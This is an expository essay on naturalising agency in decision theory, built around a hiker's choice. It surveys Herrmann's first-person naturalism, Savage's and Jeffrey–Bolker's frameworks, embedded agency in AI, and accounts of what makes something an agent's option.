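# Naturalising agency in decision theory: explaining choice and control through an agent's credences and desires

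## Credences, desires and the problem of fitting choice into nature

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she does not know everything that bears on her choice. Its Bayesian form describes an agent by how strongly she believes various claims and how much she wants them to be true. To naturalise agency in decision theory is to explain choice and control using only these beliefs and desires, so that an agent who thinks of herself as part of nature can still tell which matters are up to her. The most developed attempt is Daniel Herrmann's doctoral dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023). Roughly, he proposes that an agent takes herself to control a matter when her beliefs about it follow her desires.

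### The hiker's decision

A hiker in a mountain hut has to decide whether to cross a pass or stay. A storm may come. Crossing is worth −100 to her in a storm and 100 in good weather, and staying is worth 0 either way.

"A storm comes" and "I cross" are propositions, things that can be true or false. We can picture a proposition as the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, in which it is true. The propositions the hiker can entertain form an algebra: if she can entertain A and B, she can also entertain "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". Her credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, a number P between 0 and 1. Credences obey the rules of probability, so she gives 1 to what she is certain of, and when two propositions cannot both be true, her credence in "one or the other" is the sum of her credences in each. A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is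 true. "Storm" and "clear" form one partition, and "I cross" and "I stay" form another.

Suppose her credence is 0.3 that there will be a storm and, because she is undecided, 0.5 that she will cross. Suppose also that she treats the two as independent. Her credences in the four combinations are as follows.

| | Storm | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cross | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| I stay | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
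| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Her conditional probability for a storm given that she crosses, written P(storm | cross), is the share of crossing cases that have a storm, which is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. She calculates the expected value of an act by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability given the act and adding the results.

Crossing: 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 100 = 40

Staying: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0 = 0

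So she should cross. If her credence in the storm is p, crossing is worth 100 − 200p, and she should stay once p rises above one half. This is the core of the standard theory, which Steele and Stefánsson summarise in *Decision Theory*as the rule that one should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability.

Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* supplies Herrmann's framework, extended the sum from acts to propositions of every kind. The desirability of a proposition A, written U(A), is how good the agent expects things to be if A is true. For any partition S₁, S₂, … it comes to

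U(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × U(A and S₂) + …

A proposition A has a desirability only where P(A) is above 0, since calculating a conditional probability involves dividing by P(A). On this scheme, "the weather is clear" has a desirability just as "I cross" does. In the hiker's case it is 50, because she crosses in half of the clear cases and gains 100, and stays in the other half and gains nothing.

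The 0.5 that she gives to crossing is an act probability, a credence about which of her present options she will take. Some philosophers deny that such a number belongs in a model of her decision. Her choice does not depend on it here, because crossing has a value of 40 for any act probability strictly between 0 and 1.

### Two rules for choosing

Under the evidential rule, an agent should choose the act with the highest desirability, the one that would be the best news if she learned she was going to perform it. She takes into account everything the act is evidence for, whether or not the act causes it.

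Under the causal rule, an agent should choose the act that would bring about the best results. To evaluate an act A, she weights each possible state S by its causal probability P(S\A), which is her credence in S on the supposition that she brings A about. Under the evidential rule, she instead uses P(S | A), her credence in S on learning A.

For the hiker as described so far, the rules give the same result. They differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose that falling air pressure before a storm makes her lethargic without her noticing, that she knows this generally happens to her, and that today her credence in a storm is 0.6. The probability of a storm is, say, 0.4 given that she crosses and 0.8 given that she stays. By the evidential rule, the value of crossing is 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 100 = 20, so she should go. But crossing does not affect the weather, so the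 causal probability of a storm is 0.6 whatever she does. By the causal rule, the value of crossing is therefore −20, and she should stay in the hut.

Philosophers have argued over these two rules for decades, but the problem of fitting choice into nature is not particular to either. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends a third rule, on which an agent asks what the world would look like if her decision procedure gave a different output. Critics may object that a deterministic procedure has only one output on a given input, so the agent "controls" nothing. The paper replies that a deterministic agent who follows the causal rule is in the same position with respect to her single act. This reply gives no reason to prefer the third rule to the causal one, but it does show that nobody in the dispute has a ready account of control.

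### Where the list of options comes from

In the first version of the story, crossing has a desirability of 40 and clear weather has 50. "I cross and the weather is clear" has 100, as high as any proposition in the hiker's algebra. Why doesn't she choose that proposition under the evidential rule?

The obvious answer is that she cannot choose clear weather. In the version of the rule that Herrmann quotes from Arif Ahmed, an agent should realise whichever option has the greatest news value among her options, so the answer depends on what counts as an option. Neither the table of credences nor the values −100, 100 and 0 identify "I cross" as an option and "the weather is clear" as a circumstance. The causal rule does not do so either. The hiker can suppose that she brings about a crossing, but she can equally well suppose that she brings about a clear sky, and she needs something besides the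 rule to determine that only the first is worth considering.

Decision theorists mostly assume from the start that some things are up to the agent. Bradley (2015) writes in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that an agent faces a genuine decision problem only if she has options, actions that she is capable of performing and equally of forgoing. In the usual table, the options label the rows and the states of the world label the columns. When Johanna Thoma introduces such a table for the choice of whether to live on a boat, she explains the states as conditions "out of my control". Anyone who can draw the table has therefore already sorted the world into what is up to her and what is not. Spohn openly says in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* that any practical deliberation presupposes that I have several options and am able to take each of them.

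Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, found a related gap in the desirability formula. Valuing a proposition by averaging over the worlds in which it is true treats the agent as a spectator who waits for nature to pick a world, as in a game of chance. His example is the news that Joe went to get his gun. How bad this news is depends partly on whether one can still leave in a taxi. The hiker's figure of 50 for clear weather has the same limitation. It is correct if she decides whether to cross without first learning the weather. If a reliable forecaster tells her at breakfast that the sky will stay clear, she will cross, and the news is worth 100.

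So the theory of choice begins with a list of things the agent can do, but a scientific description of the same hiker contains no such list. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, express the naturalistic view by calling an agent just another system subject to the same laws as the rest of the physical world. On that description, the crossing is an event with causes in her nerves and muscles and, further back, in her upbringing and last night's supper, and it has some probability given those causes. Herrmann adds a point that does not depend on physics. At any one possible world, each proposition is either true or false, including propositions about acts. The hiker crosses in some worlds and stays in others, but there is no world in which she does both.

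For the hiker, "I cross" is something both to predict and to decide. Much of the discussion of how these two attitudes fit together has focused on cases in which they clash. In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) gives the familiar example of Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write. She then turns to what she calls the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. The hiker is a happy case if she expects to do the sensible thing. The puzzle about options still arises for her, so it does not depend on weakness of will.

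### Sellars's two images

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave this conflict its best-known description. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962) he distinguished two pictures of human beings in the world, the manifest image and the scientific image. Both are idealisations, like a frictionless surface.

Sellars warns against treating the manifest image as naive common sense and the scientific image as its educated replacement. People working within the manifest image can be careful and critical, and they can use statistics to establish correlations between observable things, such as litmus paper turning red in acid. But they do not postulate imperceptible things to explain those correlations. The scientific image consists of what one gets by postulating such things, including particles, fields and the chemistry of the nervous system.

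Persons are the primary objects of the manifest image. Sellars imagines an earlier "original" image in which everything is a person, so a wind that blows down a house either meant to do it or was being thoughtless. The manifest image developed as people gradually stopped thinking of winds and trees as persons but continued to think of one another that way. Only persons act in the full sense, because a being must be able to deliberate to act at all, even from habit or on impulse. Sellars considers talk of an earthworm's habits metaphorical.

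The scientific image grew out of work done within the manifest image, but Sellars thinks it is complete in principle, meaning that one could state the whole truth about its subject within it, and this makes the two images rivals. He records the familiar objection that responsible persons who make "genuine choices between genuine alternatives" cannot be physical systems that evolve by natural law. The objection rightly covers statistical laws as well as strict ones, because whether the hiker crosses would be no more up to her if chance determined it than if necessity did.

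Sellars thought that this objection has an answer, though he did not work it out. He thought "she could have done otherwise" would reappear in scientific terms as an extremely complex defined concept, quite different from the thought that a sample of salt would have behaved differently in the same initial conditions. He also held that persons resist reconstruction for another reason. To regard someone as a person is to count her and oneself as members of a community with common intentions, and to think "we shall do this in such circumstances" is to rehearse an intention rather than to describe anything. He therefore wanted to join the language of intentions to the scientific image, not to derive it from that image.

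Herrmann places his work in this tradition and takes up the objection that Sellars only partly answered. He replaces metaphysically genuine alternatives with alternatives the agent is merely uncertain about, then asks what pattern in her uncertainty would make it right to say that she sees herself as an agent. This task is narrower than Sellars's because it leaves out rights, duties and communities. It is still fair to ask whether even this narrower task can be done without appealing to intentions, and Sellars would probably have doubted it.

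The strategy follows an older treatment of chance by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who did not believe that coins have objective chances. He proved that if a person's credences about a long run of tosses depend only on the number of heads and not on their order, she will behave exactly like someone who believes in a chance of heads but is unsure what it is. So believing in real chances makes no further difference to her behaviour. Herrmann likewise regards fundamental free choice as "metaphysical excess baggage". On his view, control shows up in how an agent spreads her credence over many worlds, and is not a feature of any single world.

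The baggage is an agent-level primitive, something a theorist adds to an agent's credences and desires without explaining it. It may be a power to choose, an act of choice that stands outside the order of events, or agent causation, the doctrine that a person, rather than any event in her, brings about her acts. The most modest form, and by far the most common, is a list of options that the theorist simply writes down. A theory with such a primitive may still be true, but it leaves unexplained what was puzzling about the hiker.

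### Being an agent and seeing oneself as one

It is easy to confuse the question of what makes something an agent with the question of what makes an agent see herself as choosing. Bradley answers the first by saying that agents are entities with the resources to represent, evaluate and change the world around them. An observer could check whether a creature has those resources without asking how it thinks of itself. Herrmann tries to answer the second question.

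The answers can differ in a single case. Suppose that snow has jammed the door of the hut overnight and the hiker does not know it. She considers whether to make the crossing and wrongly believes that it is up to her. Suppose instead that the door opens but a companion has convinced her that it is jammed. She could cross, but she has no decision to make, because she believes that staying is all that can happen. On an account of how she sees herself, she should have a choice in the first case and none in the second. It is no objection to the account that these verdicts don't match whether the door actually opens.

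Spohn also separates the agent's view from the observer's, but he uses the separation to dissolve the conflict with science. In the hiker's own model of her decision, the crossing has consequences but no causes. In an observer's model it has causes like any other event, and ideally the chief cause is her own deliberation. Spohn accepts that the act may even be determined. He denies that this makes the observer's view the real one, arguing that nobody can complete an empirical psychology of human action without using the norms of rational choice as a reference point. He may well be right, and if so, we cannot do without the agent's point of view. But the list of options is still something the agent brings to her deliberation. Herrmann's hiker has to hold both views in one set of credences, in which her crossing is a natural event like the storm but is also marked as hers to settle.

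Herrmann deliberately makes her an ideal reasoner as well. He distinguishes two ways of naturalising decision theory. One is to study bounded agents, whose reasoning must be computable and use little enough energy for a real body or machine to carry out. Bradley, for example, seeks norms for people who lack opinions on many matters and are unaware of many possibilities. The other is to set these limits aside and give the agent coherent credences over every proposition she can entertain, including propositions about herself. Herrmann chooses the second to separate the problem of fitting choice into nature from the problems of bounded reasoning. If an agent with unlimited powers of reasoning still cannot find a place for her choices in her picture of the world, limited reasoning is not the cause.

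An agent idealised so far that she already knew every logical consequence of her beliefs might have nothing left to deliberate about. Herrmann guards against this by taking the possible worlds to be those the agent herself has not ruled out, which may include some that are logically or arithmetically impossible. The agent can therefore be coherent and still learn something by doing a sum.

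## What naturalism requires of a decision theory

An ideal reasoner's model of the world can leave her out. The hiker might have exact credences about the snow, the wind and the state of the path, but none about whether she will be walking on it. Herrmann rules this out with two requirements on any model of an agent's thought, richness and austerity, which together he calls first-person naturalism.

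### Richness and austerity

A model is rich if it contains all of the agent's reasoning, including her reasoning about herself, and if she has the same kinds of attitudes to propositions about herself as to any others. The hiker has a credence in "a storm comes" and wants it to be false, so she must also assign a credence and a desirability to "I cross", "I slept badly" and "by noon I will be almost certain that a storm is coming". Naturalism requires richness because leaving any of the agent's reasoning out of the model in effect treats it as outside nature, and because an agent who is part of the world should count facts about herself among the facts about the world.

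Propositions about an agent's own state of mind are common in Bayesian work. According to the principle of reflection, for example, an agent's credence in a proposition should equal the credence she expects to have in it later. This principle can be applied to the hiker only if her algebra contains propositions about her later credences. But propositions about one's own credences can cause problems. Suppose the hiker always knows her own credences, and her algebra contains a proposition that is true exactly if her credence in it is below one half. If her credence in it is 0.4, she knows that it is true and should give it 1, but if her credence is 0.9, she knows that it is false and should give it 0. A rich model must either exclude this proposition on some principle or allow that she does not always know her own credences.

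A model is austere if it contains only what the agent thinks possible. Naturalists often say that a theory should not appeal to anything spooky, and Herrmann makes this requirement relative to the agent. If the hiker is certain that there are no mountain spirits, the model of her thought may not include spirits or acts that only a spirit could carry out. In practice, the model omits every proposition she gives credence 0.

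This affects regret. Suppose the hiker stays in the hut, the day turns out clear, and in the evening she thinks that she should have crossed. By then she is certain that she did not cross, so an austere model of her evening thoughts includes no crossing to evaluate. It can still include the lesson that crossing tends to go well on mornings when the sky looks like that. Much useful regret is probably no more than a lesson of this kind. But some regrets are about things that could happen only once, and anyone who thinks those regrets can be correct or mistaken will find austerity too strict.

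Both requirements are relative to the agent's own theory of the world, which may be false. Another hiker might believe that a spirit sends storms against people who cross without leaving an offering. A model of her thought can meet both requirements if it contains propositions about the spirit, the offering and her own crossing, all with credences and desirabilities. Herrmann explicitly allows gods, angels and magic on these terms, and he does not require the agent to believe in determinism or any particular kind of natural law.

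"Naturalism" may be the wrong word for so permissive a standard. Presumably this hiker could even believe that an immaterial soul makes her choices, as long as she had credences about the soul just as she has about the weather. The requirements do exclude a power of choice that a theorist attributes to her but that she has no beliefs about.

### Agents inside their environment

Researchers in artificial intelligence have met a similar problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) contrasts a dualistic agent, Alexei, with an embedded agent, Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her action is itself a fact about that environment, and since she will take only one, it is unclear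 what it means for her to choose the best. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of its environment.

Their theoretical model of a dualistic agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward across them. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI has no hypotheses about itself.

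Herrmann's naturalism covers only part of what makes Emmy puzzling. Richness puts her reasoning about herself in the same algebra as her reasoning about the world. But an ideal reasoner never runs out of memory, and Demski and Garrabrant think that an agent's limited size changes the form of its reasoning. A Bayesian starts with complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that conflict with her observations, but Emmy cannot hold even one of them in her head. Herrmann accepts that embedded agency goes further than his project on this point.

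More memory would not help with another of their examples, which is about self-knowledge. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It searches for a proof of some statement "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent proved "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. "I take the ten" would then be false, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true whatever its second half. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

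An agent who reasons with probabilities has a different problem. If she is certain that she will take the five, her credence that she will take the ten is 0, and she would have to divide by 0 to calculate what to expect from taking it. Either way, an agent who treats her own act as just another fact can become unable to compare it with the alternatives.

### Savage's theory

Richness and austerity apply to the framework a theorist uses to represent an agent. They are neutral between the rules, such as the evidential and the causal rule, that select an act once the agent has been represented. The framework most familiar to economists comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

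Savage starts with states and outcomes. Outcomes are the good and bad things that matter to the agent. States are the features of the world that she is uncertain about and, as Steele and Stefánsson explain, has no control over. An act is a function that pairs each state with one outcome. The hiker's states are storm and clear, and her outcomes are "soaked and frightened", "happily across" and "bored in the hut". Crossing is the function that pairs storm with "soaked and frightened" and clear with "happily across", and staying pairs both states with "bored in the hut".

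Savage derived the agent's credences and desires from her preferences among acts. He proved that if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one probability function over states, and a utility function over outcomes that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. To find out whether the hiker thinks a storm is more likely than a coin landing heads, for example, we can offer her a choice between a prize if there is a storm and the same prize if the coin lands heads. If she prefers the first, she thinks the storm is more likely. One of the axioms ensures that the answer does not depend on which prize we use.

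To measure everything in this way, Savage needs the agent to rank a great many acts, so he assumes that every function from states to outcomes is an act (the Rectangular Field Assumption). With two states and three outcomes, the hiker has 3 × 3 = 9 acts to rank, although she can perform only two of them. With 10 states and 10 outcomes, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion. One of the nine acts leaves her happily across the pass if there is a storm and soaked and frightened if the sky is clear. Another leaves her soaked and frightened whatever the weather. Steele and Stefánsson describe a similar act, which results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, and remark that nobody could even in principle choose to do it.

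A defender of Savage might reply that one can always imagine some mechanism, such as a fall into a stream on a sunny day. Jeffrey's example in *The Logic of Decision* is harder to explain away. He considers a gamble that brings thermonuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. Jeffrey was criticising Frank Ramsey, whose earlier theory used gambles of this kind, but Herrmann points out that the objection applies equally to Savage. To take the gamble seriously, an agent would have to suppose that somebody had made a war depend on a coin toss. This would change her view of how wars begin, so she would rank the gamble using different credences from the ones the theorist set out to measure.

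Herrmann turns this into a dilemma. If the model leaves out what the agent would have to believe for such a gamble to be available, it omits some of her reasoning and so is not rich. But if it includes those beliefs, it contains things she thinks impossible and so is not austere.

Savage's framework also fails richness in more ordinary ways. In it, the hiker has credences about states but none about her own acts. She has a credence in an outcome only given an act, and she has no desire for a state as such, though surely a hiker can hope for clear weather. The framework also doesn't represent how she comes to think that two of the nine acts are available to her this morning. It ranks all nine, and she can use that ranking once she knows which ones she can perform.

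Having each state also specify whether she crosses would not fix this, because an act must have an outcome in every state. The act of crossing would then need an outcome in the states where she stays, and no outcome makes sense there.

The failure of austerity may be easier to repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that Bradley (2007) obtained a result like Savage's without the Rectangular Field Assumption, by adding structure to the things the agent ranks. They also report that Gaifman and Liu (2018) reached essentially Savage's result while assuming only two constant acts (acts whose outcome is the same in every state). So a theorist who wants to derive credences from preferences need not accept everything that makes Savage's theory look absurd. But removing absurd acts does not by itself give the hiker any beliefs about what she will do. Spohn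 and others think she should have none while she deliberates, and would count this omission in Savage's favour.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Jeffrey removed the separation between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, the agent has credences and preferences only about propositions, which all belong to a single algebra. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the proofs.

The algebra is atomless, which means the agent can divide any proposition except the impossible one into more specific ones. The hiker can divide "I cross" into "I cross and it storms" and "I cross and it is clear", and she can go on dividing these by wind strength or by the results of more and more coin tosses. The algebra is also complete. For any set of propositions, even an infinite one, it contains the strongest proposition that all of them imply and the weakest proposition that implies all of them.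 No human can draw ever finer distinctions without limit, but Herrmann has already set human limits aside.

Because the agent can always divide propositions further, she has no outcomes in Savage's sense. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on how likely he is then to drown. On Jeffrey's theory, the value of every proposition depends on credences in this way. Herrmann thinks philosophers have made too much of this point, since one can still recover a value for each possible world from the theory.

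The hiker ranks every proposition in her algebra except the impossible one. Her ranking must be complete and transitive, so she can compare any two of these propositions, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. It must also satisfy a technical continuity condition on infinite sequences of propositions. The theory's two distinctive axioms are averaging and impartiality.

Averaging applies to two propositions, A and B, that cannot both be true. If she prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between A and B, she must rank all three equally. For her, "I cross and it is clear" has a desirability of 100 and "I cross and it storms" has −100. Joining them with "or" gives "I cross", which has a desirability of 40.

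Impartiality concerns a test for whether she thinks two propositions equally probable. For example, "I stay and it storms" and "I stay and it is clear" are both worth 0 to her. The test joins each of them by "or" to a proposition that she values differently, such as "I cross and it is clear", to which she gives credence 0.35.

"I stay and it storms, or I cross and it is clear": (0.15 × 0 + 0.35 × 100) / 0.5 = 70

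"I stay and it is clear, or I cross and it is clear": (0.35 × 0 + 0.35 × 100) / 0.7 = 50

The results differ because staying in a storm is the less probable of the two ways of staying, so averaging it with the 100 lowers the result less. If the results had been equal, the two ways of staying would have been equally probable. According to the impartiality axiom, whether the results are equal must not depend on which further proposition one uses. Broome finds this unsatisfactory, because the explanation of the axiom already relies on the expected utility theory that one hopes to derive from it. He adds that Savage's axiom about prizes has the same defect, so the circularity is no reason to go back to Savage.

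Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated the resulting existence theorem for philosophers. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are a probability P and a signed measure v such that she prefers A to B exactly when U(A) is greater than U(B), where

U(A) = v(A) / P(A).

A signed measure adds up over exclusive propositions like a probability, but it can be negative. One can think of v(A) as the desirability of A multiplied by the agent's credence in A. For "I cross", v is 0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × (−100) = 20, and dividing by her credence of 0.5 again gives a desirability of 40. Bolker's earlier mathematical paper, *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), takes its title from this kind of ratio.

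As Broome shows, averaging rules out propositions with a credence of 0, which have no desirability in any case. If the hiker preferred A to B and gave B a credence of 0, "A or B" would be as good as A, but averaging requires it to be worse. Bolker's answer was that the hiker can leave B out of her algebra, which is what austerity requires. Whether this begs the question against philosophers who reject act probabilities is a separate dispute.

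However, the agent's credence that the temperature at noon will be exactly some given real number may be 0, even though the temperature will have some exact value. Her algebra has propositions about ranges of temperature, however narrow, but none about exact values. So the theory leaves out slightly more than she thinks impossible, and may be a little less rich as a result.

### Why the credences are not unique

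Savage's theorem yields exactly one probability function. Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows many. If P and v represent an agent's preferences, then so do

P′ = cv + dP and v′ = av + bP,

for any numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc is above 0 and P′ is still a probability that is above 0 for every proposition except the impossible one. The new desirabilities are U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d). If c is 0, the credences stay the same and only the zero and the unit of desirability change, as when one switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Otherwise the credences change too. Here are the hiker's original numbers beside those we get from a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.005 and d = 0.9, a choice that is permissible as long as nothing in her algebra has a desirability of −180 or below.

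| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I cross, storm | 0.15 | −100 | 0.06 | −250 |
| I cross, clear | 0.35 | 100 | 0.49 | 71.4 |
| I stay, storm | 0.15 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |
| I stay, clear | 0.35 | 0 | 0.315 | 0 |

On the new numbers, the hiker's credence in a storm is 0.195 instead of 0.3, but she thinks crossing in one would be much worse. These changes offset each other in every comparison she makes, so she ranks propositions as before. Her credence that she will cross has risen slightly, to 0.55. Crossing used to be independent of the weather, but now the probability of a storm is about 0.11 if she crosses and 0.3 if she stays. So her preferences alone do not determine whether her crossing is evidence about the weather, and it is a further question whether they determine what she takes herself to control.

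Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, explains why Savage's theory yields a unique probability and theirs does not. Savage's agent also ranks gambles that may be causally impossible. Bolker and Jeffrey leave these gambles out, so they have too little data to fix P uniquely. One way to make P unique is to suppose that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Then c has to be 0, since otherwise cU + d would be negative for some proposition. But Broome says it is unclear what is special about the preferences of someone whose desirabilities are unlimited in both directions.

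Another remedy is to take the agent's comparative confidence as given alongside her preferences. In an atomless algebra, two probability functions that put all the propositions in the same order of likelihood must be identical (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so her comparative judgements are enough to fix P. Herrmann assumes that some condition of this sort holds, which seems fair for his purposes. Comparative confidence is a kind of belief, so it adds no agent-level primitive, and naturalism does not require a theorist to derive beliefs from preferences.

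### War, weather and a windfall

Herrmann extends Jeffrey's example of war and weather to show what an agent gains by not having to rank impossible gambles. He adds a windfall, a parcel in the post containing a billion Canadian dollars. Suppose no two of the three events can happen together, and an agent has the following attitudes:

| | Credence | Desirability | Credence × desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
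| War | 0.01 | −1000 | −10 |
| Fine weather | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Windfall | 0.0001 | 500 | 0.05 |

She prefers the windfall to fine weather. Now join each of them to war.

U(war or fine weather) = (−10 + 5) / (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ −9.8

U(war or windfall) = (−10 + 0.05) / (0.01 + 0.0001) ≈ −985

She would much rather that "war or fine weather" were true than "war or a windfall". If she learned that there would be either war or fine weather, she would give war a probability of about 2%, since fine weather is common. If she learned that there would be either war or a windfall, she would give war about 99%, since hardly anyone receives a billion dollars in the post.

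An agent who satisfies Savage's axioms cannot reverse her preference in this way when she compares gambles. Suppose a fair coin brings war if it lands heads. If tails brings fine weather, the gamble is worth 0.5 × (−1000) + 0.5 × 10 = −495. If tails brings the windfall, it is worth 0.5 × (−1000) + 0.5 × 500 = −250, so she must prefer the gamble with the windfall. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theory concerns lotteries with given probabilities, made this requirement an axiom, called independence. If an agent prefers A to B, she must also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C at the same odds.

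Independence is plausible because the odds are the same in both lotteries. In Jeffrey's theory, each part of an "or" proposition has the probability that the agent already gives it, so the odds are generally different. According to Broome, setting up a gamble alters the causal relations in the world, whereas joining two propositions by "or" leaves the agent's beliefs about those relations unchanged. The agent therefore never has to imagine that a coin toss could start a war or make a parcel arrive.

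An agent can make sense of a preference about "war or windfall" by asking how welcome the news would be, without giving up any of her beliefs about wars or the post. The preference may still strike some readers as artificial.

### A ranking without options

Jeffrey's theory thus avoids Savage's failure of austerity and largely achieves richness, since the hiker's acts and moods are propositions like any others. Yet Jeffrey himself wrote in 1977 that deliberation is a matter "not only of clarifying your preferences, but of identifying your options", and his theory represents only the preferences. He describes an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true, but the reader has to supply the notion of power.

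On Herrmann's reading, theorists developing these frameworks have derived more and more from the agent's own attitudes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived her utilities but took the probabilities as given. Savage derived the probabilities as well, but he required her to rank every function from states to outcomes. Jeffrey required her to rank only her own propositions. None of them derived what she controls, and theorists who use Jeffrey's framework still specify it separately. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), for instance, uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to model agents who refine their values. It represents an agent by an algebra, a probability, a desirability function and, as a separate item, a partition of acts.

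Broome avoids the need for an account of options by distinguishing valuing things from deciding what to do, and defending Jeffrey's theory as a theory of valuation. For the hiker who becomes lethargic before storms, crossing had a desirability of 20, although the causal rule gave it −20. As a valuation, 20 is correct, because she would have reason to be pleased if she learned that she was going to cross, whatever she ought to do. This is a reasonable defence, and ranking states of affairs by value requires no list of options. But Herrmann wants a theory of an agent who decides. Working out what she can do is part of such an agent's reasoning, so a model that omits it is not rich. This reasoning can also change her other beliefs. For example, a hiker who discovers that she can walk through a tunnel under the pass has also learned something about the mountain.

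Someone with no decision to make could have the credences and desirabilities in the hiker's table. Suppose the hiker has a sister down in the valley who knows as much as she does about the weather and the hiker's habits, and who values each way the hiker's day could go exactly as the hiker does. The sister then has the same credences and desirabilities, so she ranks these propositions in the same order, even though the hiker is deciding whether to cross and the sister is waiting to hear.

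## What makes a proposition one of an agent's options

The hiker has options about the crossing, but her sister has none. Philosophers usually explain the difference by saying that the hiker can act, try, or at least decide. We can ask whether each explanation accounts for the ability or takes it for granted.

Herrmann takes a good test case from the philosophers Marušić and Vavova, in which a marathon runner has evidence that she might "wimp out" even if she decides to run. Suppose she is halfway round the course, next to a railway station. The road beyond is exposed, and anyone who gives up there faces a long, cold walk. She is certain that she will take the train home if she decides to, but her credence that she will finish if she decides to is only 0.7.

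| | Value | Probability if she decides to finish | Probability if she decides on the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finishes | 100 | 0.7 | 0 |
| She gives up on the road | −300 | 0.3 | 0 |
| She takes the train | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Deciding to finish is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−300) = −20, so she should take the train.

### Acts within the agent's power

Jeffrey defines an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". If "I finish" is an act, the runner should compare its desirability, 100, with the train's 0, and run on. This is bad advice, because the 100 covers only the worlds in which she finishes. If "I finish" is not an act, we need to know what she is choosing when she runs on. Jeffrey's definition doesn't settle this, because it leaves "power" unexplained. David Lewis described options as the strongest propositions an agent "can make true at will", but Schwarz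 (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that Lewis does not explain this phrase either.

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, turns this difficulty into a general objection. In his example, he would rather go to a movie than stay at home with a book, but he can get there only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The possible strike should matter to his decision, but the expected value of going to the movie averages over the outcomes of actually going, so it stays the same however likely the strike is. The standard rule works only if agents can infallibly perform every act on the list, an assumption Pollock calls action omnipotence. Jeffrey's own examples, such as taking a bottle of red wine to a dinner party, do not satisfy it.

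Pollock argues that restricting the list to very simple actions does not save the rule. I turn on a light by throwing a switch, and I throw the switch by moving my finger, but normally I don't move my finger by doing anything else. However, someone with a paralysed finger can move it only with her other hand, so even this action is not always direct. Pollock concludes that nobody can perform any action infallibly, and adds that an agent may be unable even to try.

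Pollock therefore recommends evaluating conditional policies, which are plans to do something if certain conditions hold. The runner might consider the policy of trying to finish if she is able to try. This correctly includes the chance of failure in the calculation. But it explains her options no better than Jeffrey's definition does, since being able to try is another unexplained ability. In this paper, he deliberately leaves open where the set of alternatives comes from.

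Schwarz defines what an agent can do partly by what depends on the agent's beliefs and desires. If you fall out of a helicopter, you will hit the ground whatever you think or want. If you reach a junction on a hike, which way you turn depends on your beliefs and desires. This dependence is not enough, because some change in your psychology would also make you believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and you can't choose to believe that. So Schwarz adds a decision, an inner state that beliefs and desires cause and that in turn causes behaviour. You can do something, in his sense, if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if you would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires.

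A fully deterministic robot could have abilities of this kind, so the definition requires no special freedom. But it describes what the agent can do from an observer's point of view. Whether the runner can finish depends on what would happen if she decided to, and she doesn't know that. Schwarz calls the acts an agent really can perform her objective options. The options the agent compares in deliberation must correspond to these acts, with a different option for each, but must not include any information she lacks.

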